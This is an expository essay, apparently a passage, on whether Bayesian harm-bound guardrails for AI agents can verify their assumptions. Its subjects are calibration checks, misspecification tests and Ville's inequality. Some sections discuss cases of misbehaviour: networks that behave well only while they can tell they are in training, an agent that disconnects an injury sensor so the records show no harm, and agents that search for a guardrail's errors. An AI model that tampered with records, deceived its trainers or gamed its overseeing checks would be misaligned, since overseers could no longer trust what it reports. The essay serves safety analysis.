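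The target itself then comes from a network. A perfectly trained sampler would reproduce the posterior according to the language model, including its mistakes. If that posterior gives the true theory $e^{-\zeta}$ times what the correct one would, and the sampler loses a further factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$, the condition on the threshold becomes

$$\alpha < e^{-(\varepsilon+\zeta)}\,\delta\,P(i^*)$$

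$\zeta$ can easily be large. The probability a language model assigns to a text is a product over *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the model's probability for each of 200 tokens in the true theory is 5 percent too low, the product is too small by a factor of about 28,500. This is harmless if the probabilities of the rival theories are too small by the same factor, but nothing ensures that they are.

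Errors in the likelihood can be worse because they grow with the data. A program's forecasts do not depend on how a network interprets it, but here the language model's interpretation determines a sentence's forecasts. If those forecasts are wrong, the correct sentence represents a wrong theory. The supermartingale argument then fails, because it requires the data to come from the forecasts used in the reward. Realizability therefore requires both that the language contain a correct sentence and that the language model assign the right probabilities when it reads that sentence. Ranking samples by their computed rewards does not help, since the rewards contain the error.

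Language models also have trouble with coverage. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that GFlowNets built on them tend to collapse onto a narrow range of texts. Sometimes many different texts start with nearly the same words. A sampler whose explanations always began with the valve would seldom include the heater. In other cases, the texts are systematically too short or too long, which would distort any prior based on length. The paper attributes the collapse partly to repeated training on stored samples from a tiny part of the search space. Its proposed changes reduce both problems.

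### Whether a correct theory helps if training does not find it

Before most of these measurements existed, researchers argued about this question in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that presented the imitation-learning paper by Cohen and colleagues. Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its training was meant to instil.

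One commenter, who had helped write the paper that introduced the term, thought that a correct model somewhere in the class was "cold comfort" if training did not find it. The Bayesian imitator keeps considering many models, so the true one's predictions can always contradict a false one's. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts one network in small steps and ends up with whichever well-performing network is easiest to reach. That network could be deceptive and behave well only during training. The commenter also doubted that training many networks would solve this, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike.

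The post's author replied that a good search should find any model a person could think of. Scientists propose many hypotheses and design experiments to tell them apart, and a system that stopped at the first easy model could hardly do science at a human level. The critic answered that gradient descent does not have to do science itself, because it can find a network that does.

Another participant defended a different use of realizability. In a Bayesian setting, the assumption lets us treat the real world as a draw from the prior. Designers could therefore train a predictor on synthetic worlds drawn from a simple prior, and reward it for predicting well or for asking a person when unsure. If the real world is another such draw, the network cannot distinguish it from a training world, so a good record in training is evidence of safety in use. The critic objected that any competitive system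 would read text from the internet and could infer whether it was still in training. The defender replied that this objection amounts to denying realizability, so the difficulty lies in that assumption rather than in the gap between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. The critic agreed, given that definition, but doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

The GFlowNet results partly support each side. Separate networks found more of the optima than networks that shared their updates, so their failures do not fully overlap. The strongest form of the critic's argument would require full overlap. But the separate networks still missed more than two thirds of the optima, and even deliberately coordinated networks missed most of them.

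Under the defender's proposal, the predictor must fail very rarely in training to be reliable in one particular true world. If it fails in a fraction $f$ of worlds drawn from the prior, its failure rate in the true world could be as high as $f/P(i^*)$. To keep that below 5 percent in a class like the bandit's, $f$ has to be below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 61,000 synthetic worlds without a failure, as many as the samples needed to find the true theory. Someone who trusts the prior can accept a low average failure rate and run far fewer tests, but this assumes that the real world is a typical draw from the prior, while realizability only requires it to be a possible one.

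## What simulated and real data can reveal about the assumptions

Designers know which theory produced their synthetic data, so they can check how closely a network's posterior matches the exact one. Synthetic data come from the hypothesis class by construction, so only real data can reveal misspecification, meaning that no theory in the class fits. Real data can do this even though nobody knows the true theory behind them, but a poor result is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the class or in the network.

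### Simulation-based calibration

A single synthetic dataset says little. If a fair coin happens to give three heads in four tosses, the exact posterior over the three coins of the first example puts only 11 percent on the truth. A correct network would look wrong, and a faulty network that always answered "fair" would look right. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, make the same point and average over many synthetic truths instead. Their procedure has five steps:

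1. Draw a theory from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that theory.
3. Give the dataset to the network and draw, say, 99 theories from its approximate posterior.
4. Choose a quantity that every theory has, such as its probability of harm, and count how many of the 99 samples have a lower value than the true theory. This count is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

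The theory and the data were drawn together, so given the data, the true theory is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the network is exact, its 99 samples come from that same posterior, so the true theory is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99 among them.

The shape of an uneven histogram shows how the network's posteriors are wrong. Ranks pile up at both ends when the posteriors are too narrow, and in the middle when they are too wide. If the truth mostly ranks near the top, the network understates harm. With only three coins, many samples tie with the truth, and the original procedure fails even for an exact posterior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by breaking ties at random, so the check can be used for the countable classes that the harm bound needs.

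The check requires computing several hundred posteriors, which is slow with MCMC but quick with a trained network. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, therefore treats the check as routine. It also warns that passing the check does not prove that the posterior is correct, although failing it does show miscalibration.

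### Errors that pass the check

A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the basic check. The truth in step 1 and the network's samples are all drawn from the prior, so the ranks are uniform. Modrák and colleagues showed that this happens because of the choice of quantity in step 4, not because of a limit of the method itself, as many researchers had thought. If that quantity is the likelihood of the simulated data, the truth tends to rank high, because it usually explains its own data better than a random theory.

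In their tests on a simple model with three observations, checking the likelihood exposed such a network after a handful of simulations. When the faulty method ignored only the first observation, it took about 20 simulations. With 20 observations, ignoring one hardly changes the posterior, and the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of just the ignored observation revealed the problem fairly quickly, but in practice someone would have to suspect that observation first.

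Checking one quantity at a time can also miss errors in how quantities are related. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which ran 999 simulations for a model of decision-making, acknowledges this limit. For example, a network might give the right probabilities for a stuck valve and for a cracked seal, but the wrong probability that both happen at once. If harm requires both, its estimate of harm is wrong even though each separate check passes. Ranking theories by their probability of harm would test the combination directly.

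A network might also overstate harm for some datasets and understate it for others, so that the errors cancel and the overall histogram is flat. Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact posterior to the approximate one always reveals an incorrect posterior, but computing that ratio requires the exact posterior. In their experience, the likelihood is a good substitute for detecting the mistakes that people and algorithms actually make.

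The average also hides failures in rare cases. *Posterior SBC* tested two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of five observations. Neither showed a problem in 500 simulations from the prior. The paper then repeated the check around each of two datasets by drawing parameters from the approximate posterior for that dataset, simulating further data from them, and running the inference again on the original and simulated data together. Each way of writing the model now failed clearly on one of the two datasets. This extra check takes a few seconds with an amortized network, so anyone using such a network on a real dataset has good reason to run it as well.

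But neither version would reliably detect a sampler that had dropped the true theory. If a network never returns one of the 1,024 vectors in the exploding bandit, 500 simulations from the prior have only a 39 percent chance of drawing that vector at all, and one odd rank would not stand out. For a theory with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, about 3.1 million simulations are needed for a 95 percent chance of drawing it at least once.

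The check around a real dataset is worse at detecting the missing theory, because it draws its synthetic truths from the network's own posterior, which never contains that theory. *Posterior SBC* considers it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as more data come in, and for most numerical errors that seems right. A network that always leaves out the same theory is an exception, because it can perform exact Bayesian inference over a slightly smaller class, and its ranks would then be perfectly uniform.

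### Why an amortized network can drift

Talts and colleagues say that calibration does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. As Kühmichel and colleagues explain, a converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. An amortized network may not, because it has only learned to approximate that posterior on simulated data. On data unlike any simulation, its output may reflect its architecture and training more than Bayes' rule, and may not correspond to any coherent update.

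Suppose a network is trained to infer which of the three coins produced 100 tosses, and the real coin lands heads 95 percent of the time. The exact posterior puts almost all its probability on the coin biased towards heads, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.75. This forecast is wrong, but people can work out why, and no single theory in the class does better. Only about one in 19 million of the network's training datasets would contain 95 or more heads. Training therefore barely constrains the network's output on such data, and it could return 0.95 or 0.2 instead of 0.75.

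*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compared the posteriors from a neural network and from MCMC for a model of reaction times in psychology experiments. The two were very similar when the data came from the model. They differed considerably when the team added occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered, which the model did not allow for.

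The results about convergence to the closest theory describe the exact posterior, so they don't guarantee anything about a network that approximates it poorly. Such a network may also report high confidence, and the error would then go unnoticed without a separate diagnostic. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a Category 5 storm, which is so rare in the training data that a network could assign high confidence to parameters that understate the peak surge.

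### Detecting a wrong class from real data

Schmitt and colleagues developed a way to detect real data that do not resemble the simulations. Many amortized systems use one network to compress a dataset into a short list of numbers, called a summary, and another to turn the summary into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a normal distribution. If the summaries of real data do not fit that distribution, the class is probably wrong. They measure the mismatch with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, a standard distance between two sets of samples. Training requires no real data. They report that the method reliably detected mismatches on tasks from cell biology, human decision-making, disease outbreaks and computer vision.

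Using a distance as a test requires a threshold. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) sets one by computing a similar distance for simulated datasets that were not used to train the network. For a 5 percent false alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 95 percent of these distances fall below. In the paper's experiments, the test missed contamination too small to push the distance over the threshold, so it did not trigger the correction.

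A test on summaries cannot detect anything the summaries leave out. Suppose the summary of a series of coin tosses is the number of heads, and a real machine strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses there are 500 heads, exactly the number expected from a fair coin. The network would put the probability of heads on the next toss at one half, when it is actually zero or one, depending on the last toss.

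Whether a detector raises an alarm also depends on how it measures distance. None of the three coins would plausibly land heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. But the simulated counts cluster around 250, 500 and 750, and 600 is only 0.4 standard deviations from their overall average, so a detector that measured distance from that average would raise no alarm. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) warns about such errors, which leave the data inside the range of the simulations. It also points out that a single observation gives only weak evidence about the gap between a simulator and reality, while many observations give much better evidence.

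Talts and colleagues recommend using *posterior predictive checks*, an older method, alongside calibration. A statistician draws theories from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and compares these datasets with the real one. After 100 tosses that alternate between heads and tails, the posterior favours the fair coin, whose simulated sequences switch about 50 times, give or take 5. The real sequence switches 99 times, so the class is clearly wrong.

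The check depends on choosing a revealing feature, though. It also uses the data twice, once to find the posterior and again to judge it, which makes it too lenient. If the class contained coins of every bias, for instance, the posterior would always settle near the observed share of heads, so comparing numbers of heads would never reveal a problem. Schmitt and colleagues stress a further difficulty when a network computes the posterior. The check relies on that posterior, which may itself be wrong when the model is wrong, and can still look ordinary.

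*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary posterior, which converges on the closest theory, with one that is optimized for forecasting and can keep weight on several theories. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, putting 60 percent of the weight on a fair coin and 40 percent on one that lands heads 75 percent of the time gives perfect forecasts, and more data would not shift the weight onto either one. If the second posterior stays much more spread out than the first, the hypothesis class probably does not contain the true theory. The method worked on small regression problems, but detection became harder as the number of parameters grew, which is discouraging for anything like a world model.

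### Repairs

When a test detects a mismatch between simulated and real data, one possible repair is to add an error model that describes how real data differ from the simulator's output. Earlier methods fixed that description in advance, whereas O'Callaghan and colleagues train a network to learn it. They first use 100,000 simulations to train one network that imitates the simulator and another that returns posteriors. They then fit the posterior network, together with a model of random error around the simulator's output, to 10,000 real observations whose parameters are unknown. In their preferred version, the size of the error depends on the parameters. Finally, they train the posterior network further on simulations with the learned error added.

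The test used four tasks with 1,000 new observations each. The table gives a calibration score, which is zero when the network's credible regions contain the truth as often as they should. Negative scores mean overconfidence. A network whose regions never contained the truth would score about −0.5.

| Task | What the simulator got wrong | Ordinary network | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
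|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells | No dead cells in tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | No delay in weekend reports | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | 5 percent noise instead of 20 | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra | Wrong mix of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The ordinary networks were close to the worst possible score on three tasks, even though the errors were fairly modest. In the epidemic task, for example, weekend counts were 5 percent too low and the missing cases appeared on Monday. The learned error model avoided overconfidence on all four tasks, but on the pendulum it was underconfident and its estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary network's. It was also slightly too cautious when nothing was wrong with the simulator.

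For a guardrail, that caution would be a minor drawback. The larger problem is that the "real" data in these tests came from altered simulators, so the researchers knew what kind of error to expect. The method also needs more than about 100 real observations, and someone has to choose the family of error models. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that bias may remain if this family cannot express the discrepancy. In effect, the method enlarges the hypothesis class and assumes that the larger class is good enough. Random error describes noisy sensors and late reports reasonably well, but it is a poor description of an unknown mechanism that causes harm only under new conditions.

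Another repair, *MA-SBI* (2026), gives the network short texts describing the conditions under which the data arose. It was tested on five benchmark tasks, each with four possible distortions of the simulator's output. On four tasks, it nearly matched a method that was given the distortion. It fell short on the fifth, an epidemic model where the distortion rearranged the output. The approach is promising for a system that reads natural language, but someone must first notice and describe the relevant conditions.

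If people can compute the likelihood of any single theory, they can at least correct much of the drift. Ko and Domke use *importance sampling*, which moves the estimates towards the exact posterior. They draw samples from their network's posterior and weight each one by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability density the network gave it. Kühmichel and colleagues suggest a variant for datasets that look unlike the simulations. The result is still a posterior over the wrong class, and weighting cannot restore a theory that the network never samples. But if a forecast remains poor after a successful correction, the class is the more likely cause.

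### A test based on Ville's inequality

The methods so far depend on someone deciding what counts as a peculiarity in the data. Another method compares the forecasts of the exact Bayesian mixture with those of a rival forecaster. If the true theory is in the class and has a reasonable prior weight, the rival cannot outperform the mixture by much.

Let $m(Z_{1:t})$ be the probability that the mixture gave to everything observed up to time $t$, and let $q(Z_{1:t})$ be the probability that the rival gave to the same data. The mixture is a weighted sum over all theories, so it is at least as large as the true theory's own term. If the true theory has a prior weight of at least $w$,

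$$m(Z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w\,P_{i^*}(Z_{1:t})$$

and therefore

$$\ln\frac{q(Z_{1:t})}{m(Z_{1:t})} \;\le\; \ln\frac{q(Z_{1:t})}{P_{i^*}(Z_{1:t})} + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The first term on the right compares the rival with the truth. The ratio inside it starts at one. Each new observation $z$ multiplies it by the rival's forecast for $z$ divided by the true probability, and the average of that multiplier is at most one, by the same calculation as for $W_t$ in the harm bound. The ratio is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So if the true theory has a prior weight of at least $w$,

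$$\Pr\left(\ln\frac{q(Z_{1:t})}{m(Z_{1:t})} > \ln\frac{1}{\delta w}\ \text{ at some time } t\right) \le \delta$$

If the rival's lead ever exceeds $\ln(1/(\delta w))$ nats, a statistician can reject the claim that the true theory has prior weight $w$. The probability of rejecting this claim when it is true is at most $\delta$.

The French mathematician Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it in terms of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at the odds the hypothesis implies. If the gambler becomes very rich, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) notes that Abraham Wald's classic sequential test rests on the same principle. Modern versions usually start from an explicitly stated hypothesis. For instance, *Anytime-Valid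 Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the inequality to test a fully specified set of probabilities. Here the true theory is unknown, and the term $\ln(1/w)$ accounts for that.

The test does not need independent observations, so it still works when an AI system's actions affect the data. People can also watch the rival's lead continuously and stop whenever they like, because the inequality covers all times at once, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can suffice when the test has a fixed end date, if one can compute how quickly the ratio tends to fall under the hypothesis. Here that rate depends on the true theory, so the lower threshold is hard to obtain.

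In this example, the class contains the three original coins, and the data come from the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each coin in the class has a prior weight of at least 0.1, so for $\delta = 0.01$ the threshold is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. The mixture loses 2.3 nats as its weight shifts to the fair coin, which started with a weight of only 0.1. A rival that always forecasts 0.6 gains a further 0.020 nats per toss on the mixture and passes the threshold after about 230 tosses, on average. A rival that instead estimates the probability from earlier tosses, using the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$, also passes the threshold but needs roughly 350 tosses.

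The designer must choose the rival's rule before the data come in. Otherwise, they could pick the forecaster that happened to predict every toss correctly and with certainty. Against a fair coin, that forecaster would gain 0.69 nats per toss and pass a threshold of 18.5 nats after 27 tosses, even though nothing is wrong with the class. To try 100 rivals, the designer can combine them into one by averaging the probabilities they give to the whole sequence. The combined rival never trails the best of them by more than $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

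### How the prior weight limits the test

The threshold rises as the claimed prior weight falls. The table keeps $\delta$ at 0.01 and assumes a rival that gains 0.020 nats per observation, as in the coin example. It leaves out the mixture's loss during learning.

| Claimed prior weight of the truth | Threshold in nats | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ (the bandit) | 11.5 | about 570 |
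| $2^{-20}$ | 18.5 | about 920 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 73.9 | about 3,700 |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 698 | about 35,000 |

With plentiful data and a large error, even the last row is manageable. But each rejection applies only to a particular $w$. If a rival leads by 100 nats, the test gives strong evidence against the claim that the truth has a weight of at least $2^{-100}$, but none against the claim that it has a weight of at least $2^{-1000}$. Any lead, however large, is compatible with a small enough positive weight. This test can therefore refute prior adequacy at a stated level, but no finite amount of data lets it refute realizability alone, which requires only that the weight be positive.

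That matters less for a designer who uses the harm bound, because they have to commit to a weight anyway. The bound requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta P(i^*)$, so choosing $\alpha$ means claiming that the truth has a weight above $\alpha/\delta$. If the test uses the same $\delta$, its threshold for that claim is $\ln(1/\alpha)$. A guardrail with $\alpha$ at one in a million therefore loses its justification once a rival leads the mixture by 13.8 nats. Running a few good rivals alongside the guardrail would take little extra effort and would test the assumption that its guarantee depends on.

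No result can confirm realizability. If no rival has predicted the data better, the class may contain the truth, or perhaps nobody has thought of the right rival. The truth and the false theories may also agree on all the data collected so far.

The test is especially slow for rare hazards. In the earlier example, a dangerous context came up once per million observations, and the favoured theory gave the chance of harm there as 0.001 when it was 0.5. A rival theory with the correct figure would gain 2.76 nats each time the context came up, and nothing otherwise. If the mixture follows the favoured theory, passing the 18.5-nat threshold takes about seven such occasions, or seven million observations, and three or four of those occasions would end in harm. Passing a threshold of 698 nats takes about 250 occasions, with some 125 harmful events. A factory might learn from minor accidents in this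 way, but if the harm is catastrophic, even the first event is too late.

### When a network supplies the forecasts

The derivation uses the exact mixture. If a network's forecasts take its place, the rival's lead has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{q}{\hat m} = \ln\frac{q}{m} + \ln\frac{m}{\hat m}$$

where $\hat m$ is the probability that the network gave to all the data. Only the first part bears on the class. The second is the network's accumulated amortization error, and it can grow without limit. If the excess loss of 0.020 bits per toss that Chlon and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B continued, a rival that used the exact forecast would pass the 18.5-nat threshold after about 1,300 tosses, even with the true theory in the class.

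Designers can estimate the second part by running the same contest on synthetic data, where the class is right by construction. But a small loss on synthetic data does not rule out a large one on real data, because a network can drift when the class is wrong or, as the PFN experiments showed, when the inputs are unusual. The size of the disagreement among several networks reveals only the errors they do not share.

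A network can also pass when its hypothesis class lacks the true hypothesis. Some of the regression networks described earlier did well on tasks that their training prior excluded. Similarly, a network that returned 0.6 for the 60 percent coin would predict as well as any rival in the long run, although its nominal class contained only the three original coins. This helps with ordinary forecasting but not with the harm bound, because the guardrail searches for the worst credible theory in a class that still lacks the true one.

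When people can compute the normalized prior times the likelihood for individual theories, they can add up these products over every distinct theory the network has sampled to get a lower bound on the exact mixture, $m$. If the rival's lead over this partial sum stays below the threshold, its lead over the exact mixture does too, whatever errors the network has made. If the lead over the partial sum exceeds the threshold, the test is inconclusive, because the theories missing from the sum might account for the excess.

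## The case that the assumptions cannot be verified

No test can confirm a claim about the true theory's prior weight, though a rival forecaster can refute one. A sceptic would add that better tests won't help, because some theories make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe but different predictions about harm.

### Harm and the record of harm

Bengio and colleagues give such a pair of theories. The true theory, $\tau^*$, defines harm by what has happened, while $\tau^\dagger$ defines it by what the records show. As long as the recording works, both give every observation the same probability, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. Statisticians call this *nonidentifiability*. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot gives a simpler example in which tosses can reveal whether a coin has a two-thirds bias towards heads or towards tails,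 but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The harm bound for independent data rests on the assumption that all the theories predict different observations, which excludes such pairs, but the bound for dependent data allows them.

The true theory can lose its posterior weight when the recording fails. Suppose an agent finds that a machine runs faster with its injury sensor disconnected. Under the true theory, $\tau^*$, each such run injures someone with probability 0.9. Under its rival, $\tau^\dagger$, the record will certainly show no injury. The agent disconnects the sensor, someone is hurt, and the record shows no injury. That record had probability 0.1 under $\tau^*$ and 1 under $\tau^\dagger$, so the odds shift tenfold against $\tau^*$. After six such runs they have shifted by a factor of a million, and $\tau^*$ has lost its weight even though the injuries it predicted occurred.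 The guaranteed lower bound on its posterior does not help, because the data no longer come from the distribution that $\tau^*$ describes.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a low enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the credible set for as long as the recording works. Suppose $\tau^*$ again takes ten more bits to state than $\tau^\dagger$, and the data have eliminated every other theory. The posterior of $\tau^*$ is then 1/1,025. With $\alpha$ at 0.0005, $\tau^*$ stays in the set, so the guardrail uses the 0.9 and blocks the agent from disconnecting the sensor. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, $\tau^*$ is excluded, and more data of the same kind will not bring it back. If $\tau^*$ also counts tampering as harm in itself, the guardrail can try at every step to prevent the first instance of tampering, so that the records never become corrupt.

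This is a good reply because it doesn't require the data to distinguish between the theories. However, someone must choose $\alpha$ without knowing the true theory's prior weight, and the reply works only until the first failure. Sensors also fail through wear, which involves no action that a guardrail could block. And caution about a theory that no data can refute is permanent. For example, a false theory in which some harmless action causes unrecorded injuries will stay in the set if its prior weight is high enough. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. The mentor's choices would be evidence from outside the harm records, but only about the kinds of action the mentor demonstrates.

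A broader dataset would also weaken the sceptic's argument. People have discovered many cases in which a record differed from the facts, such as stuck gauges and falsified logs. The design in the 2026 paper on the Predictor could use these cases, because it treats "the log showed no injury" and "nobody was injured" as separate statements and requires future events to share causal mechanisms with past ones. Data on how other sensors have failed gives a learner some evidence about how this one might. The sceptic's argument then applies mainly to failures that nobody has ever discovered. For those, Bengio and colleagues require only that the dataset eventually reveal as much about the causal models as the observable variables can, and the prior decides the rest.

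### Errors on the questions an agent asks

Even if the exact posterior is right about harm, the guardrail has to use a network's approximation of it. Training can make that approximation accurate on most questions and still leave it inaccurate on the ones that matter.

The 2026 paper states what it needs from training as Assumption 4.13. Let $\lambda_n$ be the distribution of the queries that come up in use after training on $n$ data items. A query $(x,y)$ asks for the probability of $y$ in context $x$. The assumption is that for some tolerance $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero as training continues,

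$$\lambda_n\big(\{(x,y): |Q_t(y\mid x)-P_n(y\mid x)|>\delta_t\}\big)\to 0$$

where $Q_t$ is the network after $t$ steps and $P_n$ is the exact posterior. In words, the share of queries with a noticeable error vanishes.

From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a property they call *epistemic caution*, which concerns confident answers that the posterior does not support. For a level $\rho$, the network fails on a query if its answer is within $\rho/2$ of zero or one while the exact posterior is more than $\rho$ from that same extreme. With $\rho = 0.02$, for example, it fails if it estimates a risk below 0.01 when the exact posterior is above 0.02. Every failure involves an error of more than $\rho/2$, so under the assumption, the share of failures goes to zero once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$.

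The guarantee applies to the distribution of queries as a whole, so it still allows confident errors on rare ones. Bengio and colleagues compare these errors to the failures of well-established scientific theories when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested.

Which queries are rare depends on the agent submitting them. Suppose an agent could propose a million plans, of which 1,000 would achieve its goal. Of those 1,000, ten are safe and 990 are dangerous. The other plans are all safe. The guardrail approves every safe plan and wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a hundred, so it makes about ten errors across all the plans, or one in 100,000. But the agent will choose among the approved plans that achieve its goal, and about half of those are dangerous. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

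An agent that learns from the guardrail's decisions can concentrate much more strongly on the guardrail's errors. Assumption 4.13 also uses a single query distribution for the whole of training. If the agent adapts to each new version of the network, its queries change, and convergence on the old queries does not imply convergence on the new ones. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare does not help much either, because it relies on training not rewarding coordinated errors. An agent that searches for approval can exploit whatever errors remain, even in a network that nobody trained to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor, from the scope of their proofs.

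Search would be much less of a problem if the posterior were exact and the world were drawn from the prior. On average, one in a hundred actions assigned a 1 percent risk would then cause harm, no matter how the agent used the same data to select them. Search is dangerous because it exploits differences between the network and the posterior, or between the prior and the world.

One remedy is a safety margin. If the network's error is at most 0.004 and the limit on risk is 0.01, the guardrail can approve only actions whose risk the network estimates to be below 0.006. The 2026 paper shows that such a decision agrees with the exact posterior whenever the error is within the margin, which happens with probability at least $1-\beta$. The margin does not help with the remaining fraction $\beta$ of queries, and the agent may end up facing those queries.

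Designers could also limit the agent's search. Suppose the agent may only draw $N$ proposals from a fixed distribution and pick one. The chance that any of them falls in the failing fraction is at most $N\beta$, so the chance that the agent picks a failing one is also at most $N\beta$, however it chooses. If $\beta$ is one in a million and the agent draws a hundred proposals, that chance is at most one in 10,000. The calculation requires an estimate of $\beta$ for that distribution, and it does not cover an agent whose training has already taught it what the guardrail approves.

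The guardrail can abstain when the network is uncertain. Given the data and the prior, the statement "the exact posterior is below 0.01" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false, so the network can also estimate the probability that it is true. If the network puts the risk at 0.004 but gives that statement a probability of only 0.7, the guardrail should abstain. This catches low-confidence errors but not high-confidence ones. Abstaining is not always safe, since an autopilot, for example, cannot stop flying the plane. Bengio and colleagues note that some settings need a cautious default action instead.

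The remaining option is to use more computation per query by having the Explainer propose hidden causes and averaging over them. The same network supplies the probabilities for this answer and for a direct one, so their errors will overlap. If each missed a hazard once in a thousand cases, both would miss it more often than the once in a million expected if their errors were independent. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false reassurance is harder to sustain through explicit steps, because training penalizes steps that are inconsistent with one another. That seems right, and it would make an agent's search for the network's mistakes harder, but it does not give a value for $\beta$. They also suggest training an estimator of the network's error so that the margin can widen where the error is large, but an agent could search for that estimator's mistakes too.

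### Whether a Bayesian can vouch for its own prior

Designers could learn little from the learner's own prediction of how reliable its forecasts will be. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 30 percent of the events it gives a probability of 30 percent happen in the long run. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian always expects to be calibrated, so such a learner would predict that its forecasts will be reliable even when they will not be. Dawid considered the "destructive implications" of this result for the theory of coherence.

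A coherent forecast equals the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, so the forecaster expects the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. As the number of forecasts grows, the average difference goes to zero with probability one, but only under the forecaster's prior.

The learner that considers only the two biased coins illustrates this when the real coin is fair. Of 1,000 tosses for which it forecast heads with a probability of about 0.75, roughly 500 will land heads, while its forecasts imply 750, with a standard deviation of about 14. Yet the learner still assigns probability one to its future forecasts being calibrated, because an event with a prior probability of one keeps that probability after any data to which the prior gave a positive probability.

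Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, so an outside observer could see the problem. A guardrail, however, receives no data on whether an action it blocked would have done harm, so its record of outcomes covers only the actions it approved.

Oakes (1985) proved that no prior produces calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes. A prior that did would not need to be verified. For example, a prior's forecasts are miscalibrated if it rains exactly on the days when they put the chance of rain below one half. Every prior produces forecasts, so such a sequence of weather exists for every prior. An agent that seeks out actions whose risk the guardrail understates would create a similar pattern.

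Some subjectivists reject the test itself. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. Under that definition, every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This protects coherence from Dawid's criticism, but it also counts the learner with the biased coins as well calibrated. Long-run frequencies still matter for a guardrail, because the people who rely on it care how often harm happens.

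Belot builds on this certainty to argue more broadly that Bayesian theory makes a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory. One of his arguments concerns endless sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose each 1 marks a day on which a machine fails, and a Bayesian who sees the record day by day must judge whether the machine will ever stop failing for good. Any finite record is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* if, after any record, some continuations would bring the probability of "yes" to at least one half and others would bring it below. An adversary can then continue the record so that the probability of "yes" rises to at least one half, falls below it, and keeps alternating forever, so the Bayesian never settles on an answer.

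Belot proves that such records are typical for an open-minded prior, in the sense that all other records form a topologically negligible set. A Bayesian with this prior nevertheless gives the troublesome records a total probability of zero. Other priors fail on infinitely many records too, and also give their own failure a probability of zero.

These cases are failures of realizability. If the true record had positive prior weight, its posterior would approach one and the Bayesian learner would eventually reach the right answer. So every record that keeps the learner undecided forever had a prior weight of zero. The learner is certain from the start that this kind of failure will not happen, but that certainty is not evidence that realizability holds.

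*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) replies that Belot's topological standard defeats itself, because meeting it takes extreme prior beliefs about long-run frequencies, among other things. The paper proposes a different standard of modesty, in which people with rival opinions let new facts settle their disputes. Its argument draws on a classic theorem about Bayesians who agree on which events have probability zero. Each of them is certain that their forecasts will converge as they see the same data. That is a reasonable standard for a community of scientists, but it doesn't guarantee that the shared forecasts will be accurate. For example, two learners who both leave out the fair coin, and who start with different weights on the biased ones, will soon make nearly the same wrong forecasts for most tosses.

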